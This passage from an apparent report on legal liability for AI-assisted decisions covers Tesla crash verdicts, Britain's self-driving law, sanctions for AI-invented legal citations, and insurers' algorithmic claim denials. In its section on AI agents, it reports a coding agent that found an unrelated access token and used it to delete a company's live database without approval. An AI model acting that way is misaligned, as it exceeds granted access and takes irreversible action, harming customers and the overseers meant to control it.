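| Uphold them in full | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap them at three times Tesla's compensation | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit them to the same amount as Tesla's compensation | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Remove them | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |

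The effect of the cap depends on which figure the court multiplies. If it triples the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the cap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). The court could also order a new trial or find that Tesla owes nothing.

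### Why investigators, prosecutors and juries reach different answers

Vasquez and McGee both took their eyes off the road because of a phone. Vasquez was convicted of a crime and Uber was not charged, while in McGee's case a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. The facts of the two crashes differed, and prosecutors and the jury had to answer different legal questions.

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame, so it can list every cause that somebody could fix. It could add Uber to the list without reducing Vasquez's role in the crash. Federal law prohibits the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so jurors may never see the most thorough account of a crash.

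A criminal court considers only the defendants whom prosecutors charge, and it can convict them only if guilt is proved beyond a reasonable doubt. It doesn't divide guilt into percentages, so even if Uber had been a third to blame, Vasquez's guilt would not have been reduced by a third. Evidence is also easier to gather against one person. Prosecutors had video of Vasquez looking down and records of what her phone was playing. Any case against Uber would have involved decisions about staffing, braking and supervision, each of which the company could have defended separately as reasonable. Vasquez's plea ended the case before a trial could examine how much those decisions mattered.

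A civil jury usually has to decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Unlike the blame ratings in the bank-hacking experiments, the shares of fault a jury assigns must add up to 100 percent, so any fault it assigns to the company reduces the driver's share. Because Uber settled, no jury apportioned fault for Herzberg's death.

Vasquez worked for Uber, and employers usually have to compensate people whom their employees negligently injure while working. How a jury divided the blame between Vasquez and Uber might therefore have made little difference to Herzberg's family. An employee who approves an AI agent's actions for the company deploying it is in a similar position, although in an extreme case she could also be prosecuted.

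### Immunity for the "user-in-charge" in Britain

Britain has legislated to settle part of the question before a crash happens. Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person is the "user-in-charge" of a car if all of these conditions apply:

- The car has a self-driving feature that the government has authorized for use with a user-in-charge.
- The feature is engaged.
- The person is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it.

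Section 47 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, she has not committed an offence.

The protection depends on the government's judgment that the car doesn't need the driver's supervision. To pass the self-driving test in the Act's first section, a car must be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in the locations and circumstances for which the government authorizes it. A car does not count as travelling autonomously if a person has to monitor it so that they can intervene immediately. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the authorization must also specify where the feature may operate and how the driver turns it on and off. Vasquez and McGee would not have been protected, because both had to keep watching the road.

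The user-in-charge still has duties. Section 47 doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or having no licence. She must also take over when the car signals her to, and if she doesn't do so in the time allowed, she loses the immunity even though she isn't driving. If she takes over and the car's earlier driving leads to an offence, she remains protected as long as she drives as carefully and competently as the law requires.

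In her place, an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, is responsible for how the car drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Regulators can fine it or suspend the car's authorization. A car that needs no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*. Under a 2018 law, people injured by a self-driving car can claim from its insurer without waiting, as Angulo did, for a court to divide the blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

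An approver could not easily claim similar protection. The British immunity applies when the government has decided that the machine can work safely without a person watching, whereas a deployer that requires approval has decided that its AI agent can't. But the Act's handover rule suggests that it is fair to blame an approver only if the system gave her a clear request and enough time to respond.

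The Act became law in May 2024, but section 46 did not take effect then, and the official online text marks some provisions as not yet in force. Shoosmiths warns that the government still has to write many of the detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

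## Lawyers and insurance doctors who sign what a machine produced

Britain's user-in-charge escapes prosecution because the government has decided that the car can drive without her. American lawyers who use AI don't have that protection. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, so the judge punishes the lawyer if the filing cites a case that an AI system invented. A doctor's signature, by contrast, can help a health insurer. Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Cigna over software that allegedly denied their claims, and both companies reply that doctors made or approved the denials.

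In each of these settings, a person is supposed to sign before the machine's output affects anyone. That is closer to approving an AI agent's proposal than watching the road from a self-driving car is, though none of these systems is clearly an agent. Lawyers ask an AI system for text and file it themselves, UnitedHealth's tool makes predictions, and Cigna's tool matches codes.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

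In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than generative AI. At least one lawyer must sign every written motion. By filing it, the lawyer certifies that, as far as she can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who never looked up the cases she cites has made no such inquiry, whether a junior colleague or a chatbot supplied them.

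In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the rule placed a personal duty on the signer, so judges could not use it to punish the signer's firm. A 1993 amendment reversed that, and a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The rule also limits sanctions to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position from repeating the violation.

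A lawyer's duty to check what she signs is easier to meet than the duty of an engineer who approves an AI agent's commands. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case exists by searching a legal database. Checking that the case supports her argument takes longer, but the search is enough to catch an invented case. An engineer may have no equally quick way to learn whether anybody still needs the data on a storage volume.

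### Sanctions from 2023 to 2026

The first widely publicized sanctions came in June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm a joint $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges ChatGPT had named as authors of invented opinions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions kept by the Paris-based law lecturer Damien Charlotin, lists ten invented cases in the filings.

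Three decisions from 2025 divided responsibility in different ways:

- In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who had used AI $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two colleagues whose signatures were on the motion had not read it, and the judge fined them $1,000 each.
- In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100, mostly to cover the other side's costs. One firm had sent the other an outline containing AI-generated citations, and nobody at either firm checked them. He imposed no penalty on the individual lawyers.
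- In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT. The others, who included the head of the practice group, had not checked them. The judge did not punish the firm, because she found that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such errors.

The Wyoming case is the closest to one in which a person clicks "approve" without looking. The lawyer's signature alone made her liable, but the judge punished the person who had introduced the false citations more severely. The Alabama decision shows that a supervisor can share the penalty and that a firm can avoid it by having good rules. Firms therefore have a reason to write rules even if they don't give their lawyers time to follow them.

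By 2026 such decisions had become routine. In the copy of the database from early May, Charlotin lists 15 entries for lawyers dated between April 23 and May 6. Seven record a sum of money, with a median of $2,500. Some of the others are orders asking a lawyer to explain, so penalties may have followed. The heavier outcomes from those two weeks included these:

| Case | Court | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
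| *Payne v. State* | Supreme Court of Georgia | Six-month suspension from appearing before that court, and 12 hours of training, for a prosecutor |
| *Ibach v. Stewart* | Supreme Court of Alabama | $17,200, a restriction on filing and a referral to the bar |
| *Fuller v. Hyde School* | Federal court in Maine | Brief struck out, training for the lawyer, and new procedures at the firm |

Charlotin's entry on the Georgia case names a judge as well as the prosecutor. The Supreme Court cancelled the lower court's order, but the entry records no penalty for the judge.

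#### Why the software companies do not pay

Three of the 15 entries name legal research products that are sold to lawyers by LexisNexis and by Thomson Reuters, which makes CoCounsel. In each, the lawyer paid the recorded penalty, which was between $1,001 and $2,500. Rule 11 covers lawyers, firms and the parties to a case, so it doesn't apply to a software company that neither signs the filing nor takes part in the lawsuit, however misleading its product was. A lawyer could try to sue the company separately, but she would first have to explain why she hadn't checked the product's output.

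Lawyers who buy specialized software still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though these tools retrieve real documents before they answer. That figure covers other errors as well as invented cases. The library also notes a recent state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers already had to check, but the rule makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

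### Lawyers who admit the error and lawyers who hide it

Judge Castel made clear in *Mata* that the cover-up had made things worse. The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases. The two lawyers stood by the filing instead of withdrawing it, and when the judge ordered copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

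Candour helped the individual lawyers in *Lacey*. The official accepted their apologies as sincere and saw no point in punishing them further, though their firms still had to pay. In *Wadsworth*, the judge gave the lawyers credit for admitting the mistake, paying the other side's costs and changing their practices. The lawyers in *Johnson* also admitted the error and apologized, but the judge removed them from the case because she thought the usual fines were not working.

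An early admission therefore improves a lawyer's chances of leniency but doesn't guarantee it. The sums lawyers and firms pay are a poor guide to how much candour helps. The lawyers who concealed their error in *Mata* faced a $5,000 penalty, while the firms in *Lacey*, whose lawyers were candid, paid about six times as much. But Judge Castel set the *Mata* penalty to deter such conduct, whereas most of the *Lacey* sum reimbursed the other side's costs. In one of the April 2026 entries, Charlotin records a $1,500 sanction for a lawyer who blamed viruses and malware on his computer, which is less than the sanctions for several lawyers for whom no such excuse is recorded.

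Under Rule 11, correcting an error quickly protects a lawyer more reliably before a judge gets involved. An opponent who plans to ask for sanctions must first send the request to the lawyer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If he does, the opponent can't file the request, but the judge can still act on his own initiative, as Judge Castel did.

Heavy penalties for an error give a lawyer a reason to hide it, while penalties for hiding it and leniency after a prompt admission give her a reason to come forward. The same can be true for approvers at other organizations. In court, however, hiding an error offers little protection because the opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes in the filing. Employers often lack such a check.

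### Do personal sanctions deter?

After *Mata*, the programmer and writer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, called that assumption naive. The count had already passed 100, and it has grown much further since:

| Date | Cases in the database | New entries per day since the previous count |
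|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

The 2025 totals come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The October total comes from Vaquill AI, a software company, which also reports that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States.

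The judge in *Johnson* reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. Those cases show that sanctions failed to deter the lawyers involved, but they don't show how often sanctions work, because judges never see the errors that lawyers corrected for fear of being sanctioned.

The number of recorded cases is the product of three quantities:

recorded cases = filings that used AI × share with invented material × share that somebody catches and records

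Suppose lawyers and others file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1 percent contain an invented case, and judges and opponents catch 20 percent of those. The database gains 200 cases. The next year they file a million such documents, but they check more carefully and only 0.5 percent contain an invented case. Judges now know what to look for and catch 40 percent. The database gains 2,000 cases, ten times as many, although each document is half as likely to contain an invented case.

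These numbers are invented, but both use and detection have probably risen. More people have AI tools, and judges and opposing lawyers now expect false citations. Charlotin also sells an automated reference checker, and other lawyers send him cases. The Stanford CIS analysis of which American lawyers file such papers says its sample became outdated almost immediately because new incidents were so frequent.

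The increase may have stopped, since the last two rows of the table show the database growing by about five cases a day in both periods of 2026. If AI use kept growing over that time, recorded cases per AI-assisted filing fell. Lawyers may have become more careful, perhaps from fear of sanctions. But newer AI systems may also invent fewer cases, judges may no longer mention every false citation, and Charlotin may be unable to keep up. The dates on which he added cases also differ from the dates of the decisions.

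The total is a particularly poor measure of how lawyers respond because most of the recent entries aren't about lawyers. Of the 43 entries dated from April 23 to May 6, 2026, 25 concern people who represented themselves. They have no law licence to lose, judges usually only warned them, and many had probably never heard of *Mata*.

That difference could provide a better test. Researchers could run a reference checker on random samples of filings by lawyers and by people representing themselves, from before and after a court imposed a severe, well-publicized penalty. If invented citations became rarer only in the lawyers' filings, the penalty would be a plausible reason. Checking random samples would also count errors that nobody had noticed.

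Even good evidence that sanctions deter lawyers would not easily apply to people who approve an AI agent's actions. A lawyer who looks up every citation will catch nearly every invented case, so punishing her for missing one mostly punishes her for not looking. An approver who catches 95 percent of harmful proposals can still let several through in a year. Sanctions can push a lawyer to do a simple check she would otherwise skip, but they can't help an approver catch a harmful action when her screen doesn't show the information she needs.

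### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. Some patients need weeks of care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The plans cover this care only while it is medically necessary. A program called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need it by comparing her with similar patients in a database of six million. The company behind the program, naviHealth, began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company the following year for $2.5 billion.

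The lawsuit began in November 2023. One of the plaintiffs is the estate of Gene Lokken, who entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth accepts that it did not pay for the care he received after it ended his coverage, but disputes most of the rest of the case.

#### What the patients allege

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and cut off payment when the predicted stay ended. They also allege that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. If that is true, the employees took part in the decisions but had little freedom to use their judgment. The plaintiffs take these claims from reporting by the health news site STAT, and no court has yet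 decided whether the claims are true.

The best-known allegation is that the model has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this figure on appeals, alleging that more than 90 percent of the denials were reversed through internal appeals or by federal judges who hear Medicare disputes. They did not test the model's predictions against how long patients really needed care. They make the claim about reversals "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.

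The reversal rate covers only denials that patients appealed, so it can't be treated as the error rate for all decisions. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those 180 denials were probably wrong, but nobody has reviewed the 99,800 that patients didn't appeal. The error rate among those could be much lower, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It could also be high, because very ill patients may be unable to appeal even when they are right.

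The 0.2 percent figure is also weak because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. UnitedHealth Group objects in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the 90 percent figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans.

#### What UnitedHealth replies

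UnitedHealth says doctors made every decision to deny care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed staff, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians. The director reviews the patient's information against Medicare's criteria and decides "without relying on nH Predict".

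The company says coordinators use nH Predict to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies. Even if a doctor makes every denial independently, a patient whose predicted stay is short may be reviewed sooner, which gives the company an earlier opportunity to stop paying.

If UnitedHealth is right that physicians made every denial, any pattern of wrongful denials is evidence about how those physicians worked. The company would no longer need to defend the model, but if their denials were often reversed, it would need to explain why.

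#### What the judges have decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025), and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so his ruling is not a finding that nH Predict denied anyone care.

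In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. These records could show whether the alleged 1 percent target existed. She did not require the company to disclose the program's source code, and she left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

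She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the patients' account, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so stricter human reviewers could also have caused the increase.

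No judge has yet allowed the patients to sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), their request is due on December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on September 1 Judge Elkins extended the deadline for the patients' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

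### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's program, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is simpler. It compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's policies don't list the procedure as necessary for that diagnosis, PxDx flags the claim, and a medical director can sign off on a denial. Healthcare Dive reports that Cigna says the program does not use AI. The program still raises the question of how much a person must do before a machine's proposal becomes that person's decision.

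In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), patients allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures come from an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. Together they imply this much review time:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Together, the doctors would have spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials, or about 1.2 seconds on each. The engineer in the earlier calculation, with 18 seconds for each of an AI agent's proposals, would have about 15 times as long. The patients allege that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

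In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information before they agreed to a denial. Cigna also says that PxDx speeds up the approval of claims that qualify, and that its doctors can reverse a denial if a patient appeals with more information.

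Cigna's best argument is that some denials don't require much thought. If a policy clearly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who has already studied the policy may learn nothing from the patient's file. But that argument implies that the doctor adds little to a decision mostly determined by the software and the policy. The patients reply that California law requires a licensed physician to decide whether care is medically necessary. A doctor who never opens the file also can't notice that a patient is an exception or that somebody entered the wrong code.

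On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits, but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News reports that he relied on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. He did not decide how long the doctors spent or whether their review was adequate.

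By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed deadlines of October 29, 2026, for the patients to ask to represent a wider group and January 11, 2027, for Cigna to reply. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

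### When the signer protects the organization

The patients did not name any individual doctor as a defendant in either case. In the mock-jury experiments, by contrast, the radiologist was the only person jurors could hold liable. So far, therefore, the insurers' doctors are not moral crumple zones in Elish's sense. Their signatures may protect the companies without the doctors taking any public blame.

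This protection depends on what the patients have to prove. Judge Tunheim limited the UnitedHealth case to whether the company followed its plan documents, which promised human decision-makers. UnitedHealth could therefore defeat the contract claim by showing that doctors made the decisions, even if some were medically wrong. Patients can challenge a wrong decision through Medicare's appeals process, but they allege that UnitedHealth undermines it by issuing a new denial whenever someone wins an appeal.

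Patients may also struggle to show that software handled their claims, because insurers hold the records, as Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* points out. A false citation is easier to prove, since anyone can search for the case and the lawyer's name is on the filing.

Killoran and Park use the UnitedHealth case to argue that responsibility can spread across developers, administrators and automated processes until no one is clearly responsible. That describes the public argument better than the lawsuit. UnitedHealth has owned naviHealth since 2020, so the patients can sue the developer and the deployer together. They need to show what the organization had its employees do, but not which employee was at fault.

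Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signed a filing after 1.2 seconds could not claim to have made a reasonable inquiry, and her firm would normally share the penalty. If judges held insurance doctors to the same standard, the companies would have to show that each doctor was licensed and signed the decision, and also had the time, information and freedom to disagree with the software.

The most useful evidence would be how often Cigna's medical directors rejected the denials that PxDx proposed. If they rejected a substantial share, their review was real, even if it was fast. If they almost never rejected one, either PxDx was almost always right or the directors were not checking. An independent review of a random sample of the denials, using the patients' full files, could show which.

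## What the law says about users, deployers and developers of AI agents

A lawyer who signs a court filing is subject to a rule on signatures, but no such rule covers an engineer who approves an AI agent's command. If the command destroys a customer's data, the customer has to rely on the ordinary law of contracts, negligence and defective products, along with a few newer statutes on AI.

In the opening example, a software company's engineer approved deleting a storage volume that held customer records and had no backup. Suppose one customer is a bakery in California, which spends $40,000 reconstructing its orders and accounts. Another is a retired teacher in Munich who stored scanned family photographs with the company and pays €900 to have the surviving prints scanned again.

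A similar deletion reportedly happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem and tried to fix it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database. By Brinsa's account, nobody approved the deletion. The case also shows that "the developer" can be more than one company, since Cursor built the agent and Anthropic built the model it ran on.

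### Why the software company usually pays first

The bakery and the teacher each have a contract with the software company but none with the agent's developer. Their simplest claim is that the company promised to store their data and failed. Contracts for online storage often exclude compensation for lost data or limit it to the fees paid. American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, while European consumer law gives the teacher some protection against unfair terms.

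The bakery could also sue the company for negligence. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, that someone failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the loss. Employers are usually liable for their staff's carelessness at work, so the bakery could hold the company liable for the engineer's carelessness without suing her. Clicking "approve" was her job, so the company could not plausibly argue that she was acting for herself. The bakery could sue her too, but it would have little reason to, because the company has more money.

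But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Whether deleted data counts as damaged property is unsettled in many places. If it doesn't, the bakery may recover only what its contract allows.

#### Was the approval careless?

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for carelessness. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

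cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose one proposed deletion in 500 would destroy data worth $40,000, so the expected loss from each deletion is $80. Keeping a copy for 30 days costs the company perhaps $5, so it was negligent not to keep one. The engineer's check takes three minutes, or about $3 of her time. If it catches 80 percent of harmful deletions, it prevents an expected loss of $64, so skipping the check looks negligent too.

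The value of each precaution depends on whether the other is taken. If the company keeps a copy, a mistaken deletion might cost only $200 to reverse. The expected loss then falls to 40 cents, so the engineer's $3 check is no longer worth making. Her click was so dangerous only because the company had no backup. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but it shows why a judge could find both the engineer and her managers careless and still consider the managers' failure more serious.

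### What the agent's sales contract says

After paying the bakery, the software company may try to recover the money from the agent's developer. The contract between them usually makes that difficult. Three major vendors' terms, in their 2025 versions, dealt with the customer's responsibility like this:

| Vendor and terms | Who is responsible for checking and acting |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, service terms for AI services | The customer should evaluate output, with human review where appropriate, and is responsible for actions based on it |
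| OpenAI, business terms | The customer is responsible for evaluating output and for how it uses it |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | The user is responsible for the actions that the service takes on the user's behalf |

None of these terms depends on whether the user clicked "approve", so an engineer who lets the agent run unattended has accepted the same responsibility as one who reads every command. An engineer's approval is still useful evidence for the developer, because it makes it harder for her employer to argue that the agent exceeded its instructions.

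All three vendors' business contracts also limited most claims to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the software company pays $200 a month for the agent, it could recover at most $2,400 of the $40,000 it owes the bakery. The vendors' promises to defend customers against lawsuits mainly covered copyright and similar claims, not deleted data.

Such terms are common in software sales. Vendors can reasonably argue that a developer charging $200 a month can't know whether a customer will connect its agent to a test folder or to a hospital's records, and that the customer can keep backups. But the terms bind only the parties to the contract. The bakery never agreed to them, so they don't prevent it from suing the developer directly.

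### Claims against the developer in the United States

A direct claim would probably rest on product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. The bakery could argue that the agent's design was defective because its approval screen displayed an irreversible deletion like any other request. Or it could argue that the developer failed to warn users that the agent might label live data as unused.

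American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed, but other courts have treated software as a service. Product liability also generally requires injury to a person or damage to property other than the product, so the bakery would face the same dispute about whether data is property.

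The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would create federal product liability rules for AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, developers would be liable for defective designs and for failing to warn. The summary defines a deployer as a person who "uses or operates" a covered product, and a company can be both developer and deployer, as Amazon was with Kiro. The bill's sponsors argue in its text that such rules would encourage safety and give developers and deployers more certainty.

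### California's AB 316

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law firm Baker Botts says some developers had tried this defence, and describes the ban as narrow.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so the bakery still has to prove negligence, a defect or a broken contract. An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee discusses the bill alongside the state's older general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. AB 316 prevents a company from avoiding that rule by arguing that its software was an independent wrongdoer.

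Three kinds of argument remain open:

- **Causation.** The developer could argue that the records were already corrupted, or that someone else deleted them.
- **Foreseeability.** The software company could argue that nobody could reasonably have expected the agent to classify a live volume as unused.
- **Comparative fault.** Any defendant may present evidence that another person or organization was at fault.

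According to a California Legislature analysis, the Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify its effect on defences and evidence. The argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do can still come close to the forbidden argument that the agent did it by itself, because both describe much the same event. Judges will have to decide how to distinguish them.

The comparative fault argument matters most to an approver, because a developer that can no longer blame its agent can still blame the engineer who approved the agent's proposal. The law therefore gives the developer a reason to require approval for every risky action and keep a record of each approval. This makes little difference to the bakery if the software company is liable for its engineer anyway. Also, in California, a defendant who shares liability for a financial loss may have to pay all of it and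 then seek contributions from the others. The Florida judgment against Tesla, by contrast, covers only Tesla's own share.

AB 316 also applies to the engineer, since she "used" the agent. If the bakery sued her, she could not defend herself by saying that the AI chose the volume. She could still point to her employer's missing backup and the developer's uninformative screen.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

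The teacher in Munich has a clearer claim against the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, though a substantial update can bring an existing agent under the new rules.

The teacher has to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her loss. She doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive covers destroyed data that the owner did not use for professional purposes, so it covers her photographs. It would not cover the bakery's accounts even if the bakery were in Munich.

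The new rules make technical evidence easier to obtain. If the teacher presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the teacher shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

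#### Would the engineer's approval protect the developer?

Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The engineer is a third party here, so if the agent was defective, the developer owes the teacher the full €900 even if the engineer approved the deletion without reading it. The directive also invalidates contract terms that exclude or limit the developer's liability to injured people. The developer may still seek a contribution from the software company under national law.

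The approval matters more in deciding whether the agent was defective. The developer would argue that it designed the agent to work with a human approver, and that the two together were safe when people followed the instructions. The teacher could reply that courts must consider a product's foreseeable use. Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests would support her, since a developer that knows this can expect users to approve some bad proposals. No court has yet decided such a case under the directive.

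#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a developer's or deployer's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

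A European business that loses its records must therefore prove fault under national law, without those presumptions. A claimant who can't see how the agent works may find it easier to prove that a named engineer at the deployer clicked "approve" too quickly than that the developer trained the agent badly.

### Human oversight and incident reports under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI before anyone is harmed, with its strictest duties reserved for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or access to essential services. Three of its articles bear on approvers:

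| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days after a death |

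Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments now in force, postponed them. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education must now comply from December 2, 2027, and AI embedded in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, both give these dates.

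Article 73 appears to have kept its original date of August 2, 2026, because the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in one of the postponed sections, so companies will probably have little to report under it before December 2027.

The agent that deleted the bakery's records is probably not high-risk, because it looks for unused storage and doesn't make decisions about people. None of the three duties would then apply to it, even though the deletion was irreversible. An AI system that ranked job applicants would be high-risk even if a manager could easily correct its mistakes. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, but the danger of approving an agent's actions depends largely on the agent's permissions.

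Where Article 73 applies, its deadline generally runs from when the developer learns of the incident. A deployer that discovers an incident must immediately tell the developer, but the deployer may depend on an approver to report it. An approver who fears dismissal could therefore delay the reports the law requires from both companies.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

On May 28, 2026, a Munich court considered a version of the argument that responsibility passes to whoever could have checked. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), one summary described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each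 violation.

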